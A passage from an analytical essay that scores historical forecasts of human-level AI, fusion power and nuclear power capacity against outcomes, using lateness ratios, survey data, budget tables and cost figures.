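| Minsky, AI substantially solved | 1967 | 1987 to 1997 | Open or very recent | About 2 to 3 |

The median of the eight rows is at least 3, though this depends somewhat on how the forecasts are read, and it will rise as long as some forecasts remain unresolved. Every forecast that gave a date set it too early. But the table includes these forecasts because they are famous, and three of the eight rows come from a single lecture.

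### What other experts expected

Several well-informed people at the time were much more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no computer expert, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy also tried to persuade him, without success.

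Shannon had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began as an organised field, but he didn't share the optimism. He expected remarkable progress in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years and nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group didn't expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider thought the wait might be ten years or five hundred.

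Muehlhauser was also impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 RAND report argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. He considers Dreyfus largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Not every sceptic had seen the real difficulties. The librarian Mortimer Taube had attacked AI four years earlier with much weaker arguments.

These examples fit the planning fallacy, since the most optimistic forecasters were predicting the progress of their own research. They are weak evidence, though, because historians looking for early sceptics were bound to find some. Researchers can avoid this problem with a survey that puts the same question to a whole group.

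In 1972 somebody polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results without explaining how the poll was done or who had run it. One question asked when there would be a computer system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives these figures:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers | Due | Lateness ratio if still open in 2026 |
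|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | At least 2.7 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | At least 1.1 to 2.7 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Too early for most |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives a different account of the same poll, reporting that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. It also describes them as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer, so the disagreement may only be about how to count people who chose exactly 20.

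By Muehlhauser's figures, the median respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022. If the answers in that range were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014, and the lateness ratio is now about 1.3. The famous forecasts have a median ratio of at least 3. We would expect this difference if selective memory had made early AI researchers look worse than they were.

The comparison needs care for two reasons. First, the poll came after several years of disappointing results, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. Second, only 54 years have passed since 1972, so a fifty-year forecast can't yet have a ratio above 1.1, however wrong it turns out to be. More than two fifths of the respondents gave answers that no one could test until very recently.

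The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, most of the others thought it was substantial, and a few thought it was overwhelming. Michie regarded the poll as a record of opinion and wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

### Forecasts for particular products

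Experts were far more optimistic about particular products. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, thought machines were still remote from human levels of thought. To find out what might come sooner, they ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Forty-one AI experts took part. The researchers' 1974 article gives the dates by which the group expected prototypes of nine products:

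| Product | What it would do | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Recognise people by voice, face or fingerprint | Late 1970s |
| Order taker | Answer spoken questions and take orders | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose patients from tests and questions | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble goods by sight and touch | About 1980 |
| Universal game player | Learn a new game as a person would | By 1980 |
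| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming information and draw conclusions | Early 1980s |
| Robot tutor | Teach almost as flexibly as a person | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s |
| Artificial organs | Replace organs under computer control | Mid-1980s |

The article gives only these central dates, so it doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. A separate workshop of engineers agreed that all nine were feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years.

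Factories had robots with simple vision by the early 1980s, close to the expected date. The talking typewriter was late, with software for dictating continuous speech reaching ordinary buyers in 1997. That gives a ratio of 2.0 if we count from 1973 and accept more errors than a good typist would make. The universal game player was later still. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone in 2017, but the experts' machine was also supposed to play bridge, Scrabble and Monopoly, so the ratio is at least 6.3.

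Firschein and colleagues knew that forecasters tend to overestimate short-term progress and underestimate long-term progress. One critic told them that AI researchers were like a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the Moon. Firschein's team also doubted its method. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disliked the questionnaire filled it in half-heartedly. The most knowledgeable tended to rate their expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, so the best-informed answers got too little weight.

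These were ordinary experts, so fame can't explain their optimism. Researchers in the same field were cautious about human-level AI but optimistic about their own next products, much as the students in the thesis experiment were too optimistic about work they were about to do. But the experts may also have misjudged which tasks were hard.

Michie explained well how that could happen. Chess looks difficult to everyone, he wrote, because most people play it badly. But after a lifetime of practice, every adult is an expert at walking through a house or picking things up, so these tasks seem easy until somebody tries to program a robot to do them.

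Michie's best illustration compares a trip to the Moon with a trip to the tobacconist. The computer on board the Apollo spacecraft helped to take astronauts to the Moon and back, but a few equations could describe its environment, and engineers had prepared a routine for every likely situation. Going to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the front door may be locked, something may be blocking the stairs, and there are other people about. Michie listed seven abilities that an intelligent system should have, such as making its own plans and learning from past failures. He gave the Apollo computer a significant mark on only one, checking its surroundings and adjusting its course.

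Even so, Michie thought that systems with all seven abilities, at the most primitive level, were "not very far off". He considered generalising from examples central to intelligence, but admitted that it was the ability researchers understood least.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In a 2012 study of the history of AI forecasting, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that people most often expected it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were writing. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers.

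Several of the early forecasts fit the pattern. Simon allowed 20 years, and Good's successive forecasts allowed 20, 16, 35 and 24. Between 1959 and 1970 Good's expected date became 15 years later, so after eleven years of research he placed the goal four years further away than he had at first. But Turing allowed 50 years, and most of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll allowed more than 20, so the pattern is far from universal.

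The collection is also less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts worked for an organisation with links to both groups. Agreement among friends who read each other's work is weak evidence of how people in general forecast AI.

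Muehlhauser also argues that AI researchers went through only one wave of promising human-level machines, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, contrary to the familiar story that they have done so repeatedly. The second boom, in the early 1980s, centered on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Some of these worked. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation configured orders for new computers and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

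Part of his evidence is that the collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. This is weak evidence, because he has good reasons to think the collection is unrepresentative. In addition, Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which seems more ambitious than an improved ordering system.

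Researchers' statements during the boom support him better. In 1984 a panel of senior AI scientists warned their colleagues against inflated expectations, and their moderator, Drew McDermott, was already worried about an "AI winter". Minsky, also a sceptic by then, told Fortune that year that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper.

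## Fusion power forecasts, scored

The best-known fusion forecasts were made in the same years as the early AI forecasts and often also predicted success within twenty years. But "fusion power" can mean several different achievements, some of them decades apart, so a forecast's score depends on which one the forecaster meant.

### What a reactor has to achieve

Atomic nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide very fast, which in practice requires temperatures of about 100 million degrees. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries about a fifth of the energy and can stay in the plasma and heat it.

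The plasma also loses heat all the time. In a 1955 report for Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory, John Lawson worked out how good the conditions must be for fusion to make up for the losses. The Lawson criterion involves the temperature T, the density n and the energy confinement time τ, which measures how well the plasma holds its heat. For a plasma to keep itself hot, the heating from helium must at least match the loss:

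(n/2) × (n/2) × S × E ≥ 3nT / τ

Half the nuclei are deuterium and half are tritium. S measures how readily they react at that temperature, E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and 3nT is the heat stored in each cubic metre, with T in units of energy. Rearranging gives nτ ≥ 12T / (S × E).

Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, S grows roughly as the square of T. Physicists therefore multiply both sides by T and use one figure, the triple product nTτ, which has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre. A plasma at 170 million degrees with 1/250,000 the particle density of air would need a confinement time of about two seconds.

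There are two main approaches to fusion power. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma in a ring-shaped chamber and is meant to keep the heat in for seconds. A laser machine crushes a tiny fuel capsule to enormous density, so that much of the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it flies apart.

### From gain in the fuel to cheap electricity

Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Because a fifth of the fusion energy heats the plasma, a steady plasma with a gain of Q needs Q / (Q + 5) of the triple product at which a plasma heats itself entirely. Break-even (Q = 1) requires a sixth of that triple product, and Q = 10 requires two thirds.

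The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed break-even in December 2022. According to EnergyNow (2023), about two megajoules went into the target and three came out, but the laser needed some 300 megajoules to fire. The output was therefore about 1.5 times the energy delivered to the target, but only about 1% of the energy used to fire the laser.

Producing net electricity is harder still. A power station that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need 750 megajoules of fusion energy per shot just to run that laser, a fuel gain of about 375. More efficient lasers would need much less. A commercial plant would also have to fire several times a second, survive years of neutron damage, make its own tritium and sell its electricity at a competitive price.

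### Bhabha's two decades

Bhabha's forecast of August 1955 was due in 1975. If "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" means getting more energy out of the fuel than went into it, the National Ignition Facility fulfilled the forecast after 67 years, for a lateness ratio of 67/20, or about 3.4. If it means generating electricity, the forecast is still unfulfilled in 2026, and the ratio is at least 71/20, or 3.55.

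Reporters disagreed about what Bhabha meant. Time took him to be promising useful electric power, while Scientific American reported in October 1955 only that it would be possible to derive energy from fusion. His next sentence, quoted by the Indian think tank Gateway House, favours the stricter reading, because it says the world's energy problems would then "truly have been solved forever". A laboratory shot that uses a hundred times more energy than it releases would not solve them. A very literal scorer could instead count the Scylla machine at Los Alamos, which produced a little genuine fusion in hot deuterium in 1958. That would give a ratio of 0.15, but it would make the forecast almost trivial.

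Bhabha answered "Twenty minus two" when asked again at the next Geneva conference, according to Modern Power Systems. That conference was in 1958, so he had moved his date by only a year.

Bhabha's forecast is also hard to explain by the planning fallacy, because he wasn't forecasting a fusion project of his own. Lewis Strauss, who oversaw the secret American programme, refused to give any date that same month, according to the newspaper report *HARNESSING H-POWER*. The insider was more cautious than the outsider, although secrecy gave Strauss another reason to say little.

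### ZETA and Cockcroft's twenty years

Austin's book chapter on this period describes how Bhabha's speech and a lecture by the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov a year later raised hopes in Britain. In 1957 Harwell started up ZETA, which gave British researchers their own reason for optimism. This large ring-shaped machine sent a powerful electric current through deuterium gas. The current heated the gas, and its magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls.

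When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so the ZETA team looked for neutrons and found many. Harwell announced the results in January 1958. Its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas, and estimated that practical fusion power was about twenty years away.

The neutrons were real, but most came from a different process. In a hot gas the nuclei move in every direction, so neutrons should leave with the same average energy whichever way they go. Physicists at Harwell found that neutrons travelling with the current had a different average energy from those travelling against it. Electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which then struck others and fused. Making more neutrons this way would never produce useful power, because accelerating the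 nuclei takes far more energy than their few fusions release. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958.

Cockcroft's forecast was due in 1978 and has still not come true, so its ratio is at least 3.4. He made it while he believed that ZETA had already produced thermonuclear fusion, so part of his error came from misreading the state of the research. A year after the 1958 Geneva conference, the IAEA wrote in its bulletin that the early enthusiasm had not taken enough account of the "formidable difficulties".

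### The 1976 plan and the 1980 Act

By the 1970s, the tokamak, a Soviet design, was giving much better results, and American fusion budgets were growing fast. *Starpower*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists $33.3 million for 1972 and $166.3 million for 1976. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency in charge, set out five possible programmes, called Logics, in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Each had a different target for a demonstration reactor, a plant that would lead directly to commercial ones.

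| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II, moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

By these estimates, a slower program saves no money. Logic II costs more than Logic IV because the laboratories have to stay open twelve years longer.

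ERDA was careful by the standards of old forecasts. It said that Congress and others would decide the funding, and it allowed for surprises in the physics. At the Logic III budget, the date could move up to 1995 if results were good or slip to 2005 if they were disappointing. If results were even worse, the agency would stop and reassess.

Congress set less conditional targets in *Public Law 96-386* (1980), the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a fusion engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Nobody has built either. Targets in a law show what legislators wanted as much as what they expected. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980), the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

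| Forecast or target | Made | Due | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, gain in the fuel | 1955 | 1975 | 2022 | 3.4 |
| Bhabha, electricity | 1955 | 1975 | Open | At least 3.5 |
| Cockcroft, practical power | 1958 | 1978 | Open | At least 3.4 |
| ERDA, demonstration reactor | 1976 | 1990 to early 2000s | Budgets not provided | No score |
| Congress, engineering device | 1980 | 1990 | Open | At least 4.6 |
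| Congress, demonstration plant | 1980 | 2000 | Open | At least 2.3 |

These figures are similar to the AI ones, but part of the similarity follows from how the ratio is calculated. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would do any work has a ratio of at least 3.3, and Cockcroft's has at least 3.4, because both men allowed twenty years at about the same time and neither event has happened. Forecasts of events that have since happened are more informative. Bhabha's ratio, on the reading most generous to him that still requires a gain, is 3.4, a little lower than Simon and Newell's 4.0 for chess, but one forecast from each field is too few to establish a difference.

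### Was it a lack of money?

Supporters of fusion often argue that the forecasts were sound and that governments never paid for them. The spending figures back up the second half of that claim. PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, gives the actual budgets to set against ERDA's plan:

| Year | Logic II plan | Logic III plan | Actual budget |
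|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $689 million | $1,030 million | $322 million |
| 1996 | $571 million | $852 million | $239 million |
| 1998 | $683 million | $654 million | $232 million |

The planned sums are in 1978 dollars and actual spending is in each year's dollars, so the true gap is wider. Prices had roughly doubled by 1994, so the programme received about a sixth of the Logic III budget for that year. The United States spent $8.9 billion on magnetic fusion up to 2000, less than 60 per cent of what Logic III required between 1978 and 1998, even before correcting for inflation. Congress also withdrew the United States from ITER, the large international tokamak project, in 1998, though the country later rejoined.

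Under the rule for conditional forecasts, ERDA's dated programmes are therefore all untested. Logic I, the forecast that a practical reactor might never be built, came closest to what happened. All-geo, a blog that retells the popular "Fusion Never" version of the plan, rightly adds that there is no proof a larger budget would have worked.

Later findings in physics suggest that Logic III would have been late too. In 1976 the electrons in a typical tokamak plasma reached 1,000 to 2,000 electronvolts, or about 12 to 23 million degrees, and a reactor needed about 10,000. ERDA warned that theory predicted a significant change in how heat escapes at temperatures above those reached so far. In the early 1980s researchers applied much stronger heating and found that the confinement time fell as the power rose. In 1982 a German team discovered a way of running a tokamak, now called H-mode, that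 roughly doubled the confinement time and recovered much of the loss.

The Logic III schedule required a decision in 1979, before H-mode was discovered, on the next big machine, which would start up in 1985. Engineers would have had to choose its size before anyone understood the problem, and it would probably have fallen short. More money might have led to an earlier discovery of H-mode by paying for more experiments, but it is hard to see how it could have done so by 1979.

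The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton is a useful check because the government did fund it. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982. That gives a ratio of 1.3, better than the 1.6 for the students' theses. Its designers had hoped to approach break-even, but its best gain, in the 1990s, was about 0.3.

Funding therefore explains much, but not all, of the delay, and probably most of the gap between 1998 and today. It doesn't excuse Bhabha's or Cockcroft's forecasts, because neither made his date depend on a budget.

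### Progress and receding dates

Fusion experiments improved even as the forecast dates for fusion power slipped. Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu compared published results from decades of experiments with the Lawson criterion in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), and updated the comparison in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The best triple product in tokamaks rose by a factor of roughly ten thousand between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling about every two and a quarter years, a pace similar to that of computer chips. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England reached a gain of about 0.67.

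After that, tokamak records hardly improved for a quarter of a century, because the next step needed a much larger machine and nobody had finished one. Results had improved quickly while governments were building new machines, so the stall after construction stopped is better evidence for the underfunding defence than the missed dates are.

The planned dates slipped even during the good years. ERDA's reference date for a demonstration reactor was 1998. By 1990 American planners were aiming for 2020, and in 1995 an official review panel endorsed a goal of about 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The date had slipped 27 years in nineteen years. The panel called the goal reasonable if the funding came, but warned that it probably wouldn't. The budget was supposed to reach $860 million in 2002 but was actually $248 million.

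*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reviews 45 texts published since 1986 and records how far away each placed fusion. Its fitted curve puts a first demonstration plant 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The researchers conclude that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away is now wrong.

The figures support a gloomier reading. Over thirty years, the predicted wait for fusion power shrank by only a year and a half, whereas accurate forecasts would have shortened it by thirty years. The expected date therefore moved more than 28 years later.

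The sample is also poor. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as estimates, so they recorded a remark that fusion "has always been 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years. They admit they had no systematic way of finding texts. Their straight-line trends are not statistically significant, and the two slopes are swapped between the article's text and its table. The curved trends are significant, and the fall in optimism they show around 2000, followed by a recovery, is plausible. But the sample contains no texts old enough to show how the scientists of the 1950s and 1960s changed their minds.

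### Fusion in late 2026

ITER, in southern France, is still under construction. Its engineers lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). They expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that assembly is about six months ahead of the schedule adopted in 2024. Research is due to begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039, but ITER will never generate electricity.

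The 2039 date is itself four years later than the one planned in 2016, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. That delay would give the 2016 forecast a ratio of about 1.2. Part of the delay came from faulty components. Chip.pl reports that engineers had to remove an installed section in July 2023 because its edges were the wrong shape for welding and cooling pipes had cracked. ITER has fallen behind schedule despite a large budget shared by seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China.

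Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets, in Massachusetts. It plans to start operating SPARC in 2027 and then reach a gain above 1, according to an article reposted in BrothersJudd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). In 2021 the company was aiming for 2025, so even if it meets the new date, the start will have taken six years instead of four, a ratio of 1.5. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) also expects its first power plant, ARC, to supply 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s. ARC's design partly depends on SPARC, which the company hasn't yet tested. The company also has investors to persuade, and it raised another $1 billion in July, according to Proctor's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026).

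One optimist, a plasma physicist writing anonymously in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), attached probabilities to dates, putting the chance of achieving fusion at 80 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2040.

Lasers are still the only machines to have produced more fusion energy than the fuel received. According to the unofficial tracker Fusion Energy Timeline (2026), the National Ignition Facility raised its record in April 2025 by producing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.1. The laser needs 300 megajoules to deliver that light, so the fusion output was only about 3 per cent of the energy used.

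## Forecasts for nuclear power stations and nuclear-powered transport, scored

Fission was further along than fusion in the 1950s. Enrico Fermi's team had run the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, so forecasters knew that a controlled chain reaction was possible. They still had to predict what engineers could build around a reactor (capability) and how many customers would buy it (deployment), and they made large errors on both.

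### The Nautilus and the first power station

Around 1950 Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of the American submarine reactor, set January 1955 as the date for a nuclear submarine to go to sea. The Nautilus sailed under nuclear power on 17 January 1955, so the forecast's lateness ratio is almost exactly 1. The technology also spread quickly, and the US Navy commissioned its last diesel attack submarines in 1959.

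Rickover was forecasting his own project, and the planning fallacy should be strongest in such forecasts. But he had plenty of money, and his team tested a prototype of the reactor on land in 1953, nearly two years before the submarine sailed. The navy was also an unusual customer because it cared little about the price. Diesel engines need air, so only a nuclear submarine could stay submerged for long periods.

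Rickover's team also managed the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It was part of a five-year programme that ran to 1958, and it reached full power in December 1957. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, note that the station never had a chance of producing electricity at an economic cost. Its sponsors had built a nuclear power station on time, but they still didn't know whether anyone would want to pay for more.

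### Forecasts for 1980

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast about 40 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1980. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The country had about 52 gigawatts at the end of 1980, so the forecast was fairly close but too low.

Other forecasts for the same year were too high. A panel led by Robert McKinney told Congress in 1956 that capacity might reach 135 gigawatts, according to Time's *Atomic Energy*. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants*, an article published after the ordering boom of 1966 and 1967, lists the Commission's own revisions:

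| Forecaster | Made | Forecast for 1980 | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney panel | 1956 | 135 GW | 38% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1962 | 40 GW | 130% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1964 | 60 to 90 GW | 58 to 86% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1966 | 80 to 110 GW | 47 to 65% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1967 | About 150 GW | 35% |

The Commission's forecasts became less accurate as 1980 approached. It kept raising them because utilities were ordering reactors much faster than it had expected. In the first nine months of 1966, utilities announced more than 17 gigawatts of new nuclear plants, compared with 5.5 in all of 1965, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*.

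Those orders partly reflected artificially low prices. Manufacturers had won early customers by offering complete power stations at fixed prices, and General Electric admitted in its 1966 annual report that these commitments were still hurting its earnings. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, expected nuclear electricity to cost it 2.40 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2.90 for coal. A year later it found the two about equal. Resources warned at the time that nobody had enough operating experience to confirm the projected costs.

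Utilities expected less nuclear capacity than the Commission did. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports that the Commission kept its central forecast for 1980 at about 150 gigawatts even after an industry survey of utilities had produced a total of 113. The utilities' forecast was still more than twice the capacity they actually had that year.

### Forecasts for 2000

The forecasts for 2000 missed by much more. American capacity that year was 98 gigawatts.

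| Forecaster | Made | Forecast for 2000 | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1962 | About 700 GW | 14% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1972 | 825 to 1,500 GW | 7 to 12% |
| Atomic Energy Commission, low case | 1974 | 850 GW | 12% |
| ERDA, low case | 1975 | 625 GW | 16% |
| GAO, before the Three Mile Island accident | 1979 | 340 GW | 29% |

The 1972 range comes from Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, and the 1974 and 1975 figures come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Even the Commission's low case for 2000 exceeded the actual capacity of all American power stations that year, about 810 gigawatts.

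The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* attributes a forecast of 1,200 gigawatts to the Energy Information Administration, but that agency has existed only since 1977, when official forecasts were already much lower. The figure falls within the Commission's 1972 range, so it is probably a Commission forecast credited to the wrong agency and shouldn't count as a separate error.

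GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, also projected that if the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one, capacity would reach 152 gigawatts and stay there through the early 1990s. Actual capacity levelled off at about 100 gigawatts because utilities abandoned many plants for which they had permits.

Global forecasts were no more accurate. In 1974 the IAEA expected more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. The actual figure was about 350, at most 10 per cent of the forecast. A later IAEA forecast, based on 1978 data, put nuclear output in 2000 at 5,720 to 9,140 terawatt-hours. Actual output was about 2,500, or 27 to 44 per cent of the forecast.

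These errors are as large as any in early AI forecasting. Most of the AI forecasters were wrong about what machines would be able to do, whereas reactors worked as the Commission expected, but utilities built only about a tenth as many as it had forecast.

### Demand for electricity

*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) describes how forecasters usually estimated future nuclear capacity. They projected electricity demand, generally by extending past trends, and converted it into the number of power stations the country would need. Then they subtracted the existing stations that would still be running and assigned a share of the remainder to nuclear power.

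Electricity demand had been rising steeply for a long time. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* puts American generating capacity at 102 gigawatts in 1955 and 480 in 1975. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, demand grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 2.9 per cent a year from 1974 to 1993. They attribute the slowdown to the oil price shocks, which encouraged efficiency, to the decline of heavy industry, and to slower sales of electrical appliances.

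The method magnifies any error in the demand forecast. Suppose a country has 100 gigawatts of power stations, none of them nuclear, and plans to make half of all new capacity nuclear. If demand grows by 8.3 per cent a year for 26 years, the country needs about 800 gigawatts, so it builds 700, 350 of them nuclear. If demand grows by only 2.9 per cent a year, it needs about 210 gigawatts, so it builds 110, 55 of them nuclear. The country then needs about a quarter of the total capacity forecast but builds less than a sixth of the nuclear capacity forecast.

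Slow growth in demand could therefore have caused most of the shortfall by itself, though the Commission had partly allowed for it. In its lowest 1974 scenario, the Commission assumed that efficiency would improve and projected American energy use of 135 quadrillion British thermal units in 2000. Actual use was about 99 quadrillion. The country used roughly three quarters of the energy in that scenario but built only about an eighth of the reactors, so something else also kept utilities away from nuclear power.

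### Construction costs, interest and regulation

Gielecki and Hewlett give the costs of 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and without interest:

| Construction began | First estimate | Actual cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
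| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned from experience, but too slowly. They raised their first estimates in every period, but costs rose faster. For the plants begun in 1976 and 1977, they expected to pay $794 per kilowatt, though plants begun eight years earlier, many of them already running, had cost $1,062. Utilities could have based their estimates on these past costs, which were in the industry's own accounts. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, the utility underestimated its final cost by about 14 per cent on average.

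One reason was that manufacturers made reactors bigger before anyone had much experience with small ones. Holl and colleagues report that utilities in 1967 were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest in operation produced 255. Most American plants were also custom-built, so builders learned less from earlier projects than they could have.

Interest added to these costs. American banks charged their best customers about 5 per cent in the mid-1960s and briefly more than 20 per cent around 1981. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over six years and borrows at 6 per cent, interest adds about 20 per cent to the cost by the time the plant opens. If construction takes twelve years and the rate is 12 per cent, interest adds more than 120 per cent. Some of that only makes up for inflation, but the utility has to find the money before it has any electricity to sell. High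 rates hurt nuclear power more than its competitors, because construction typically accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

Stricter regulation raised costs too, especially after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The average large plant employed 150 people in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. In 1978 a typical plant had one person in oversight for every 23 in production, and by 1990 the two groups were almost equal in size.

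The market for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for ending nuclear construction there. Utilities placed their last reactor order of the twentieth century in 1978, and none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978 was ever finished. The accident delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive. France kept building reactors of the same general type through the 1980s and got about three quarters of its electricity from them by 2000, so the technology itself was not the obstacle.

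Of the four causes, the evidence best supports slowing demand as the main one. Demand slowed at the right time, and the slowdown also reduced the need for coal-fired stations. Cost and interest explain why utilities that still needed new stations turned away from nuclear ones. These two causes are hard to separate because each year of delay added interest and gave regulators time to require further changes.

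### Why the 1962 forecast did better

The Commission's 1962 forecast came within 25% of the result, while its 1974 forecast was about nine times too high, even though the Commission knew far more about nuclear power by then. In 1962 only six large nuclear plants were operating in the United States, and none was competitive. By 1974, 44 reactors had operating licences.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of year. The same 1962 report also forecast capacity for 2000. Energy from Thorium's *1962 AEC Report to Kennedy on Nuclear Power* quotes a memoir by Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which he recalled that this forecast was about 700 gigawatts and had seemed "quite reasonable" to him. Its delivered share is 14 per cent, only slightly above the 12 per cent of the 1974 low case. Both forecasts required capacity to grow by about 15 per cent a year for decades.

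The forecast for 1980 was fairly accurate because two errors offset each other. The Commission foresaw neither the rush of orders after 1965 nor the cancellations after 1973. Reactors took many years to build, so most of those running in 1980 had been ordered during the rush and not cancelled, and the cancellations had their full effect only later.

Better information also misled the later forecasters, because most of it was about what utilities intended to do. At the end of March 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission counted 26 gigawatts of licensed reactors, 52 under construction and 119 on order. Its low forecast for 1985 was 230 gigawatts, more than all of these together, but the United States had only 79 that year. Counting only the reactors already licensed or under construction would have given 78, which was almost exactly right. That was partly luck, since utilities abandoned some of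 the reactors they had started and finished some they had only ordered. In 1967, the same method would have given 14 gigawatts for 1980, which was badly wrong.

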